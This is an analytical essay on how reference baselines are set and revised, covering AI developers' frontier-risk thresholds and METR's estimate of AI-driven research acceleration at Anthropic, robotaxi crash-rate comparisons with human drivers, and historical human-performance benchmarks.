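OpenAI presumably chose 2021 because it came before ChatGPT, which makes the baseline roughly an internet without useful chatbots. Nobody can give a control group that internet today. Active Site came close when it blocked AI tools for half of the novices in its laboratory trial, but they could still use every article and video published since 2021. If the newer material helped them, the trial measured a smaller uplift than it would have against OpenAI's 2021 baseline.

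OpenAI judges AI that speeds up AI research by comparing its researchers with their own "2024 baseline". A model reaches the High threshold if it helps them as much as "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". Those researchers already had GPT-4 in 2024 and o1 from that September, so the comparison covers only what AI has added since. OpenAI also can't go back to 2024 to measure the baseline, and its staff and projects have changed.

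The Critical level also uses 2024 as a baseline. A model reaches it if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keep that up for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which a fivefold speed-up would cut to about four weeks. This implies that the original step took about 20 weeks. However, OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, first showed o3 about 14 weeks later, in December, and released it in April 2025, about 31 weeks after o1's launch. A fifth of the time is therefore just under three weeks if the step ended when o3 was first shown, or just over six if it ended at release.

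The 2024 baseline belongs to the self-improvement category, which OpenAI created when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. At that time, 2024 was just the previous year. In the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, self-improvement was part of a broader category called Model Autonomy. That version also had four risk levels, and OpenAI could release only models that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards. The revision removed the two lowest levels.

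### How Anthropic's threshold lost its years

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) introduced a threshold for models that can do or greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic originally defined a "dramatic acceleration" as making two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. In March 2025 it separated dramatic acceleration from the ability to automate entry-level research. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, then changed this threshold again in April and July.

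The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer names any years. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must observe or expect double the rate of progress "compared to both the rate we'd expect and the fastest rate of extended progress" that it has seen without significant help from AI. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers for at most five times the cost.

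Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years multiply capability by 9 × 9 = 81, so a year at double the rate must also multiply it by 81, far more than twice 9, or 18. On a logarithmic scale, the yearly gain simply doubles, because log 81 = 2 × log 9. Epoch's index works this way, so rates of progress on it can be compared in points per year.

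The change from an average to the fastest observed rate makes the threshold harder to reach, unless progress was perfectly steady. The change makes sense because a long average includes slow years, so AI research could exceed double that average in a busy period unrelated to automation.

The July revision also excluded cases where AI only offsets a slowdown in progress. Suppose an index rose 14 points a year before AI helped with research and would now rise only 7 without that help, because new ideas are harder to find. If it still rises 14 with AI, then AI has doubled the pace compared with what one would otherwise expect, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold. It reasons that the slowdown might go on cancelling AI's contribution, while the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. That is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but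 a company could become heavily dependent on AI researchers without crossing it.

One named year remains in the policy. The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist whom it would "otherwise" have to recruit. In a footnote, one example of "otherwise" is a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. That baseline includes GPT-4, so AI's contribution looks smaller against it than against the tools of 2021. The threshold for known weapons, which is closer to OpenAI's, includes no year.

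### Freezing the year or moving it

The case for a fixed year is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards once AI raises novices' success rate at some dangerous task by 10 percentage points:

| Best tool available | Novices who succeed | Gain over the previous tool | Gain over 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 10% | – | – |
| Model A | 15% | 5 points | 5 points |
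| Model B | 21% | 6 points | 11 points |
| Model C | 28% | 7 points | 18 points |
| Model D | 36% | 8 points | 26 points |

A company that compares each model with the previous one never has to act, even though novices end up more than three times as likely to succeed. If it uses 2021 as the baseline instead, it has to act at Model B.

The case for moving the baseline uses the same table. If Model C belongs to a rival and anyone can download it, a company that withholds Model D prevents at most 8 points of extra success and cannot undo the other 18. The comparison with 2021 therefore exaggerates the effect of the company's decision, and the company may give up a useful product for little safety benefit.

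Comparing a model with a fixed year measures how far AI as a whole has raised the danger, while comparing it with the latest available model shows what one more release would add. If every company uses the second comparison to justify its own release, the increases can add up to a large one, even though the developers of all four models can truthfully say that they added less than 10 points. This justification also requires that people can get equivalent help elsewhere. A rival's model with the same benchmark score may be expensive or refuse dangerous questions.

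Even when the reference year is fixed, a gain in success rates does not show how likely a catastrophe is. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends basing thresholds on absolute risk above a baseline, such as a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that could not have happened without AI. Such risk is closer to what people care about, but far harder to measure than the success of novices in a laboratory.

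OpenAI combines the two approaches. Its biological threshold keeps 2021 as the reference year, but a clause on "marginal risk" lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

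The last condition limits a race to the bottom, because if two developers both followed it, neither could lower its safeguards below the other's. It gives less protection when a rival has almost no safeguards, since OpenAI could then remove most of its own and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk would have to prevent that, and OpenAI itself judges whether its decision meets that condition.

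Anthropic moved further in this direction when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under the earlier version, it had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It reasons that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development.

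When Anthropic relies heavily on this argument to go ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. A purely moving baseline would not show this absolute risk.

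Competitors can also raise Anthropic's obligations. Anthropic says it will delay development if it has a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and is clearly ahead of competitors. The delay would last until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with a model past that threshold can make such an argument, Anthropic says it will match or exceed their overall protection.

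The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, uses a model as the reference point. A developer can avoid an independent external evaluation for a given risk by showing that its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. In outline, the new model must do at most negligibly better on relevant quick benchmarks and have no known difference that would increase the risk. The developer must also know enough about the reference model to compare the two models, and have no good reason to think that the reference model's risk is unacceptable.

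This last requirement distinguishes the Code from the companies' clauses on marginal risk. A rival's reckless release can weaken the case for safeguards at OpenAI or Anthropic, but it makes a poor reference model under the Code. Developers also seldom know enough about a competitor's closed model to use it as a reference, so they will usually compare a new model with one of their own. Small differences could still add up if a developer compared each model with the previous one. If a 1-point difference counted as negligible each time, the total drift could reach 5 points after five models, but only 1 point if all five were compared with the same reference model.

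OpenAI therefore has more than one standard to meet. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which partly overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, describes how the company follows the Code and California's frontier AI law.

A fixed date can also mark the level below which a developer needs only light testing. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies with less advanced models, lets them skip the more thorough evaluations while their models stay behind "the frontier of general AI capabilities of early 2024", a date the template offers as an example. This threshold gets stricter without revision, because fewer new models are behind the early 2024 frontier each year.

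### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they put in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

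METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on "well-specified tasks" at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

These figures are the team's overall judgement. The main supporting measurement that METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

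The result depends on which models METR counts. The technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anyone who can count only the public models will therefore find less acceleration. thezvi notes that the public record alone could also fit a single jump with the Mythos model and the old pace otherwise.

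Under other choices in the analysis, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. If so, their scores distort the comparison and 1.9 is the better estimate for Anthropic.

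METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, which is reasonable because developers in its own earlier trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

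The 12 is not absurd, however, because doubling progress takes far more than a doubling of researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through a rough estimate. Computing power contributes to progress too, and it has not sped up, so improvements to algorithms must come two to three times as fast to double the total. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and if labour and experiments matter equally,

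rate of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, a rate two to three times as high then takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because the easy discoveries run out sooner, and says this fits the staff's answers surprisingly well. A simple model and a casual poll can agree by accident, so the match adds little evidence.

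Outsiders can check very little of the assessment. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR concedes that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. In reply, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post.

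### Which years count as normal

METR's "twice" is a ratio, so it depends as much on the earlier rate as on the present one:

acceleration = present rate / baseline rate

If an index now rises 28 points a year, progress is twice as fast as a baseline of 14 points a year and 3.5 times as fast as a baseline of 8.

Epoch AI estimates that the best models on its index improved by about 8 points a year until early 2024 and have improved by about 14 a year since September 2024. Either period is a realistic baseline, but double the earlier rate is only 16 points a year, while double the later rate is 28. The industry's ordinary pace since September 2024 is about 1.75 times the earlier rate, so a company that chose the earlier baseline would have been near its threshold before automated research became important.

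The choice of baseline also matters for METR's time horizons. *METR time horizons now 10x year* compares the original trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months, with the trend for models from 2024 onward, in which it doubled about every 3.5 months. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year on the first trend and about 10-fold on the second. A model series that now doubles its horizon every 3.5 months is progressing twice as fast as normal if the baseline is the original trend, but at the normal rate if the baseline is the trend from 2024 onward.

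Very short periods give even more extreme rates of progress. *Over eight months of progress in two* measures the jump on Epoch's index from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, which came about two months later. If that was eight months' progress, the rate was four times normal, but this estimate is based on only two models. Anthropic's requirement of three generations stops a burst like this from becoming the record that later progress has to double.

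By starting in March 2024, METR compared Anthropic mostly with the faster of Epoch's two periods, which should make a doubling harder to find. But Epoch's rates describe the best models from any company, and Anthropic's own rate of progress could differ. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, Anthropic could have doubled its speed just by catching up with other developers. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with this explanation.

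### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

During 2026, Anthropic came closer to saying that its models had reached the threshold for automated research. In February it argued that they had not. In a May review, METR (2026) found that conclusion inadequately supported, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions.

Anthropic's public risk report of August described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the report's private version. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR concluded that the public report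 "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

The public sentence may have been accurate, but it made the result seem further from the threshold than the evidence supported. Nobody can distinguish 1.97 from 2 when the uncertainty runs from about 1.5 to 2.8. The same was true of a 4.94 percent error rate on ImageNet and the annotator's 5.1 percent.

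By early November, Anthropic had stated in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, a METR researcher who had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted parts, argued that Anthropic had probably crossed it already. METR had found that the pace was roughly double the earlier one and thought AI was responsible for most of the increase. The policy's wording also supports Cotra's view, since Anthropic has only to "observe or expect" a doubling. A company that expects to reach double the rate soon has arguably met that part of the test.

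METR's result still doesn't fully match Anthropic's wording. METR used the average over 19 months, while the policy requires the fastest extended rate without significant help from AI. If Anthropic improved faster than this average over some earlier run of three generations, the present rate is less than double the record. METR also measured well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to aggregate capabilities. In METR's separate tests that November, models did much worse at open-ended work that needs judgement.

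METR's 80 percent figure creates another problem. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 14 points in the index that used to rise 14 points a year and now rises 28, it adds 11.2 points, and without it the index would rise 16.8 points a year. The present rate is only 28 / 16.8 ≈ 1.67 times that. If "the rate we'd expect" means the rate expected now without AI's help, as the July revision seems to imply, the index would have to rise about 34 points a year to double that rate.

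But Anthropic also asks whether the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation, which would be an odd thing to add if AI already had to account for the whole doubling. Cotra's simpler reading therefore seems closer to what Anthropic intended, and on that reading Anthropic is at the threshold or very near it. To be more certain, we would need to know the fastest earlier rate and see the evidence on how much of the doubling is due to AI, but Anthropic has redacted much of what METR relied on.

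If Anthropic decides that it has crossed the threshold, its policy requires it to obtain an external review of any heavily redacted risk report on such models, but not to stop development. It also plans ambitious security research, detailed records of all critical AI development and closer tests of its models' behaviour. OpenAI, by contrast, would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, but the speed-up it counts as Critical is fivefold, while Anthropic's threshold is twofold.

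McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its pace and of where it stands against the policy. Anthropic will base that analysis on evidence it mostly keeps private, using a definition it wrote and revised twice in 2026.

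## The human driver as the standard for automated vehicles

Outsiders can check very little of Anthropic's evidence about its own pace, but much of the evidence that a driverless car is safer than a human driver. US police forces have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades, and since 2021 the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes of their automated vehicles. Researchers have built detailed human baselines from these records, but they still have to decide which human driver an automated vehicle should beat.

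### Average, attentive or careful

Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, publishes comparisons of its cars' crash rate with the average for all drivers, both drunk and sober, in the places where it operates. Waymo chose this baseline to show how its cars change the status quo. It is also the easiest crash rate to calculate, because governments count both crashes and miles.

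Waymo also compares its system with a better driver. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) rejected a comparison with only "drivers at their worst" as too easy, and proposed a "nominal safe driver" as the benchmark. Waymo now tests its system's collision avoidance against a driver it calls NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". Engineers can put the system and a model of this driver into the same simulated emergency and see whether each one crashes. But they can't calculate a crash rate per mile for NIEON, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

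British law uses a third standard, the "careful and competent" driver. Courts already judge human drivers against it, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes, and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies it to automated vehicles. A draft UN regulation also requires automated driving to be at least as safe as that of a "competent and careful human driver".

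The "competent and careful" driver was one of three options that the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland considered, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The others were a driver who never causes a crash and the average driver. The people they consulted agreed only that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general. When the government later proposed the "competent and careful" standard, 56 percent of respondents were in favour and 39 percent against.

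| Reference driver | Who proposed or uses it | Acceptable crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | Law Commissions (as an option), Waymo's public figures | Below the measured average |
| Attentive, unimpaired driver | Waymo's collision-avoidance tests | No rate per mile, only a comparison in each emergency |
| Careful and competent driver | UK law, draft UN regulation | Below average, by an unstated amount |
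| Driver who never causes a crash | Law Commissions (as an option) | Only crashes that others cause |

The average driver may crash much more often than a careful one. Suppose, for illustration, that impaired, distracted and reckless people drive 10 percent of all miles and account for 40 percent of the vehicles in crashes. The remaining, careful drivers then account for 60 percent of the vehicles in crashes and 90 percent of the miles, so their crash rate is 0.60 / 0.90 ≈ 0.67 times the average. An automated car with 20 percent fewer crashes than average would have a rate of 0.80 times the average, which is safer than the average driver but more dangerous than the careful one.

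### Counting human crashes

The human crash rate is a simple fraction:

crash rate = vehicles involved in crashes / miles driven

A robotaxi company counts only its own cars, so its crash rate should be compared with the number of crashed vehicles per mile, which is easy to confuse with the number of crashes per mile. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. In 2022, US police reported 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human baseline at about 2.1 crashes per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's rate with that figure would make human drivers look safer than they are.

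Human drivers also don't report every crash. NHTSA estimates that police never hear of 32 percent of injury crashes, so Waymo corrects the human injury-crash rate, in effect dividing it by 0.68. It doesn't correct the rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, took the opposite approach and reduced the companies' count. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 incidents with automated vehicles. For each, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 percent.

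That judgement greatly affects the result. Waymo's driverless cars had 25 crashes in the "yes" group and 39 in the "maybe" group over about 50 million miles. Counting both groups, as Teoh and colleagues cautiously did, gives a rate of 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent below the human rate of 4.06. Counting only the "yes" group would give 0.50, or 88 percent below. The researchers also checked their answers against signs of police involvement, which they found in 16 percent of the "no" incidents, 42 percent of the "maybe" and 68 percent of the "yes". These shares imply that police were involved in about 180 of the 736 incidents, compared with the 159 that the researchers considered reportable, so their method may be less cautious than they suggest. However, police may take an interest in a minor bump because one of the cars has no driver.

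A more mechanical rule, such as counting every crash after which a vehicle was towed, would be worse, because companies tow automated vehicles that can't resume driving themselves, even if they are barely damaged. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed, but 159 in which the other party's was.

The human miles used for comparison should also resemble the robotaxi's miles. Waymo compares its cars with human-driven passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues also accounted for time of day in *Do time of day and day of week matter*. Between midnight and 4 a.m. at weekends, human crash rates were 2.67 to 6.23 times the overall average.

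Insurance claims are another source of data, as are the records of human ride-hail drivers, who do the same job as a robotaxi. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo's first million driverless miles in San Francisco with 139 million miles by Uber drivers. Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles and Uber had 15.5, but Waymo's rate is based on only about 14 crashes, so chance could easily account for the difference. Cruise, a rival robotaxi company that has since stopped operating, had about 60 crashes per million miles, so Waymo's results may not hold for the whole industry. Waymo considers ride-hail drivers a potentially useful baseline but says nobody publishes verifiable data on them for a wide range of crash types.

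### What the comparisons found

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) is the most recent peer-reviewed paper that Waymo cites for its method. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo's vehicles had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than the human benchmark, 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians and 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists.

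Scanlon and colleagues extended the comparison to 127 million miles, with the benchmark adjusted for place and time of day. The independent IIHS figures cover fewer miles:

| Comparison | Type of crash | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanlon and colleagues | Any injury | 82% | 77 to 88% |
| Scanlon and colleagues | Airbag deployment | 86% | 80 to 93% |
| Scanlon and colleagues | Serious or fatal injury | 90% | 78 to 100% |
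| Teoh and colleagues | Police-reportable | 68% | 60 to 75% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Any injury | 81% | 68 to 89% |

Waymo's own page, which covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026, reports reductions of 82 percent for any injury and 95 percent for serious injuries.

These intervals cover chance variation in the number of crashes but not the choice of benchmark, which can matter more. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 6.71 for human drivers, weighted towards the streets where its cars operate. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, which includes Oakland and the suburbs, and found a police-reported rate of 1.28. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes raises that to 1.28 / 0.68 ≈ 1.88. The same Waymo rate then gives two results:

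against drivers on similar streets: 1 − 0.67 / 6.71 ≈ 90 percent fewer

against drivers in the whole urban area: 1 − 0.67 / 1.88 ≈ 64 percent fewer

Depending on the benchmark, human drivers have either ten times or almost three times as many injury crashes as Waymo. Both benchmarks are defensible. The narrower one better predicts what happens when a robotaxi replaces a human driver on the same trip, while the wider one is easier to define and requires less modelling.

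The two sources give similar rates in Phoenix and Los Angeles, where the IIHS rates after the same correction are 2.00 and 2.57, and Waymo's are 1.95 and 2.49. The gap is wider in Austin, with 2.12 from the IIHS data and 3.25 from Waymo, but still smaller than in San Francisco. Geography probably explains much of the San Francisco gap, since Waymo drives mostly in the dense city and the urban area extends far beyond it. Data errors may also contribute, since many Californian crash records lacked coordinates and the official mileage for the San Francisco area jumped in 2024.

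For all police-reportable crashes, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent judgements about which crashes are reportable may explain the smaller difference in San Francisco.

### Objections and replies

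Waymo employees wrote most of the studies of Waymo. The company replies that journals have reviewed its methods and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. The IIHS result is the best answer to this objection, because outside researchers reached a similar conclusion by a different method. But they had to use crash descriptions written by the companies and Waymo's own mileage figures, because no national rule requires companies to report mileage.

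The companies' descriptions of crashes can mislead. Jang used a language model to determine from them which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other, but the model classified only 7 of these correctly. Jang therefore used the points of contact to study rear-end crashes, and found that automated vehicles ran into others about 0.12 times as often as others ran into them. So the finding that automated vehicles seldom cause rear-end crashes doesn't depend on the companies' wording.

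Fatal crashes are too rare for a firm comparison. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million. At that rate Waymo would have had 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, so it had about a one-in-three chance of having none even if it was no safer than people. Over 271 million miles the expected number is about six, and Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistical result. It points to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where its system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, though Waymo designed the test as well as the system.

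A crash is less likely to injure someone when the automated car is empty, however well it drives. Nobody was in the car in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study. Of those 31, 6 caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 with passengers. If the empty cars' crashes had been as harmful as the others, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21, and the reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74 percent instead of 81. Jang, using data on several companies, attributes about 42 percent of the apparent difference in crash severity to empty cars. Waymo replies that an airbag goes off whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. This is a good reply, and having fewer people at risk is also a real benefit, unless robotaxis add a lot of traffic.

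The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk or distracted. Teoh and colleagues accept that it shows how people actually drive rather than how well they could, and regard both as legitimate comparisons. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warns that such averages can hide differences in experience, impairment and conditions. Waymo responds that nobody has counted the miles people drive sober and attentive.

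If the worst drivers drive 10 percent of the miles, they would fully explain Waymo's lead only if they made up 71 percent of vehicles in crashes (1 − 0.32 × 0.90). Everyone else would then match Waymo's crash rate of 0.32 times the average. That seems unlikely, especially as careless drivers also hit careful ones. In San Francisco, where the IIHS ratio is 0.65, a share of 41 percent would be enough. Waymo probably has a lower crash rate than a careful driver overall, but the San Francisco figure alone doesn't establish that.

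Many human drivers have old cars without automatic braking or other driver assistance. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo compared claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims than all human-driven cars and 86 percent fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. For injury claims, the reductions were 92 and 90 percent. These figures imply that the newer cars had about 14 percent fewer property-damage claims than all human-driven cars (1 − 0.12 / 0.14) and 20 percent fewer injury claims. Newer cars are therefore a tougher baseline, but the age of human-driven cars explains little of Waymo's lead.

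### A benchmark that has moved

Waymo's human benchmark has changed as its service has grown. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), which covered the first 7.1 million miles, used a human rate of 2.80 injury crashes per million miles. By June 2026 the benchmark was 3.77. Waymo's current rate of 0.67 is 82 percent below that figure, but would be only 76 percent below the old one.

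The new benchmark covers a different mix of cities and accounts for where in each city Waymo drives. Waymo left Atlanta out of its comparisons up to December 2025 because it had driven too little there. It has since added the city, which has a high human rate of 6.44.

Adjusting for time of day as well as place would raise the human crash rate further. Scanlon and colleagues found that people driving at the same places and times as Waymo would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall population. Without this adjustment, their 82 percent reduction in injury crashes would be about 69 to 75 percent. The adjustment is right for measuring how robotaxis change the status quo, since they drive late at night in busy districts. But drunk drivers are also more common then, so a benchmark that matches Waymo's hours more closely may be further from the careful and competent driver.

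The data on automated vehicles have changed too. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the damage threshold for crash reports, bringing it closer to the one for human drivers. Many minor crashes no longer have to be reported, so counts of minor crashes from before and after the change are hard to compare.

### Britain's standard without a number

The UK government's draft statement of safety principles, published in June 2026, sets the minimum at the level of careful and competent human drivers, although the Act allows a higher one. The government argued that nobody had defined a higher standard and that requiring one could delay vehicles that would save lives.

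The draft contains ten principles about behaviour, such as obeying traffic law and anticipating hazards, but no target crash rate. The Department for Transport reasoned that developers would not have enough British data to prove they had met one. The US figures support this. A company would need to drive about 14 million miles (3 / 0.21) without a serious-injury crash to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate of such crashes is below Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles. No company has driven that far in Britain without a driver.

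Judging behaviour avoids the wait, but examiners then have to decide what careful driving looks like. The Dutch vehicle authority's standard is a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. In Britain, the agency that runs driving tests has adapted its examiners' framework for automated vehicles.

Under the tenth principle, any human data used for comparison should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo's published crash comparisons would not meet this condition, because they cover American roads and all drivers. The Department cites them as evidence that automated vehicles can beat the average driver, but rightly adds that they may not apply to other companies or to Britain.

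The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). In October the Department still had to analyse the responses. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the industry group techUK supported the standard and agreed that it should not include a number, but asked for more guidance. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne set out a law firm's objection that being "considerate around" pedestrians and cyclists sounds weaker than the standard it is supposed to express.

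### Whether the standard should rise

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* puts the fatal crash rate for human drivers in the United States at between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, with no improvement despite better cars. A benchmark based on the average American driver would therefore have become little stricter over that period.

The British government is aiming for a much larger change, with 65 percent fewer people killed or seriously injured on the roads by 2035 than in 2022 to 2024. If it succeeds and traffic stays the same, an automated vehicle with half the average driver's serious-crash rate in 2022 to 2024 would have a rate 43 percent higher than the average driver's in 2035 (0.50 / 0.35 ≈ 1.43).

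The Act already allows for a baseline that changes over time. Besides setting the standard of a careful and competent driver, it requires automated vehicles to make the roads safer than they "would otherwise be". Even without automated vehicles, human-driven cars would be safer by 2035, so this second requirement will become stricter without being revised, unlike the baselines in some AI companies' safety frameworks, which are fixed to particular years. The government should compare automated vehicles with current human-driven cars in its annual reports, and keep the 2022 to 2024 figures to measure long-term progress.

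The argument against raising the standard is that more people may die in crashes while developers work to meet it. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation model in which deploying vehicles slightly safer than human drivers early prevented more harm than waiting for much safer ones. This result is a reason not to demand perfection, but it does not justify approving a vehicle more dangerous than the human-driven car it would replace.

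Improvements in human-driven cars will also make the comparison less clear, because much of the improvement may come from automatic braking and steering. The "human" crash rate will then partly measure other companies' software, much as it became hard for METR to study developers working without AI. That crash rate is still the right baseline for deciding whether a robotaxi makes the roads safer, since these are the cars people would otherwise drive, but it would be a poor measure of how well people drive without assistance.

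## Why baselines persist and how they are revised

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers has changed as its robotaxis have reached new cities, while speech researchers compared their machines with the same human error rate for about twenty years. The table compares these two baselines with the other main cases.

| Baseline | Who chose it | Original reason | Has the reason lapsed? | Revision | Effect on the verdict |
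|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, group of 1941 | College Board | Fair scores between sittings | Partly: linked editions do this with any group | Class of 1990 as reference, 1995 | Same ranks, but the median woman looks stronger in verbal, not mathematics |
| Switchboard, 4% human error | Lippmann | To show a wide gap | Yes, once machines came close | 5.9% (Microsoft), 5.1% (IBM) | Machines ahead or behind, depending on the figure |
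| ImageNet, 5.1% human error | Organisers | Rough estimate from a practised person | Yes, once programs came close | Five trained people and new scoring, 2020 | Programs of 2015 go from just ahead to 3–9 points behind |
| Atari tester | Google DeepMind | Same information as the program | Not within one game; yes as "human level" | World records, in some papers | Breakout: from 13 times human level to 0.46 |
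| Bar exam, February candidates | Probably Katz and colleagues | A recent chart existed | It never suited the claim | July, first-time and successful candidates | GPT-4 falls from the 90th percentile to the 68th, 62nd or about 48th (45th in Martínez's tables) |
| MMLU, imagined expert at 89.8% | Hendrycks and colleagues | Rough target for weak models | Yes, once models reached 90% | None; later tests recruited experts | A 0.2-point lead over experts means little |
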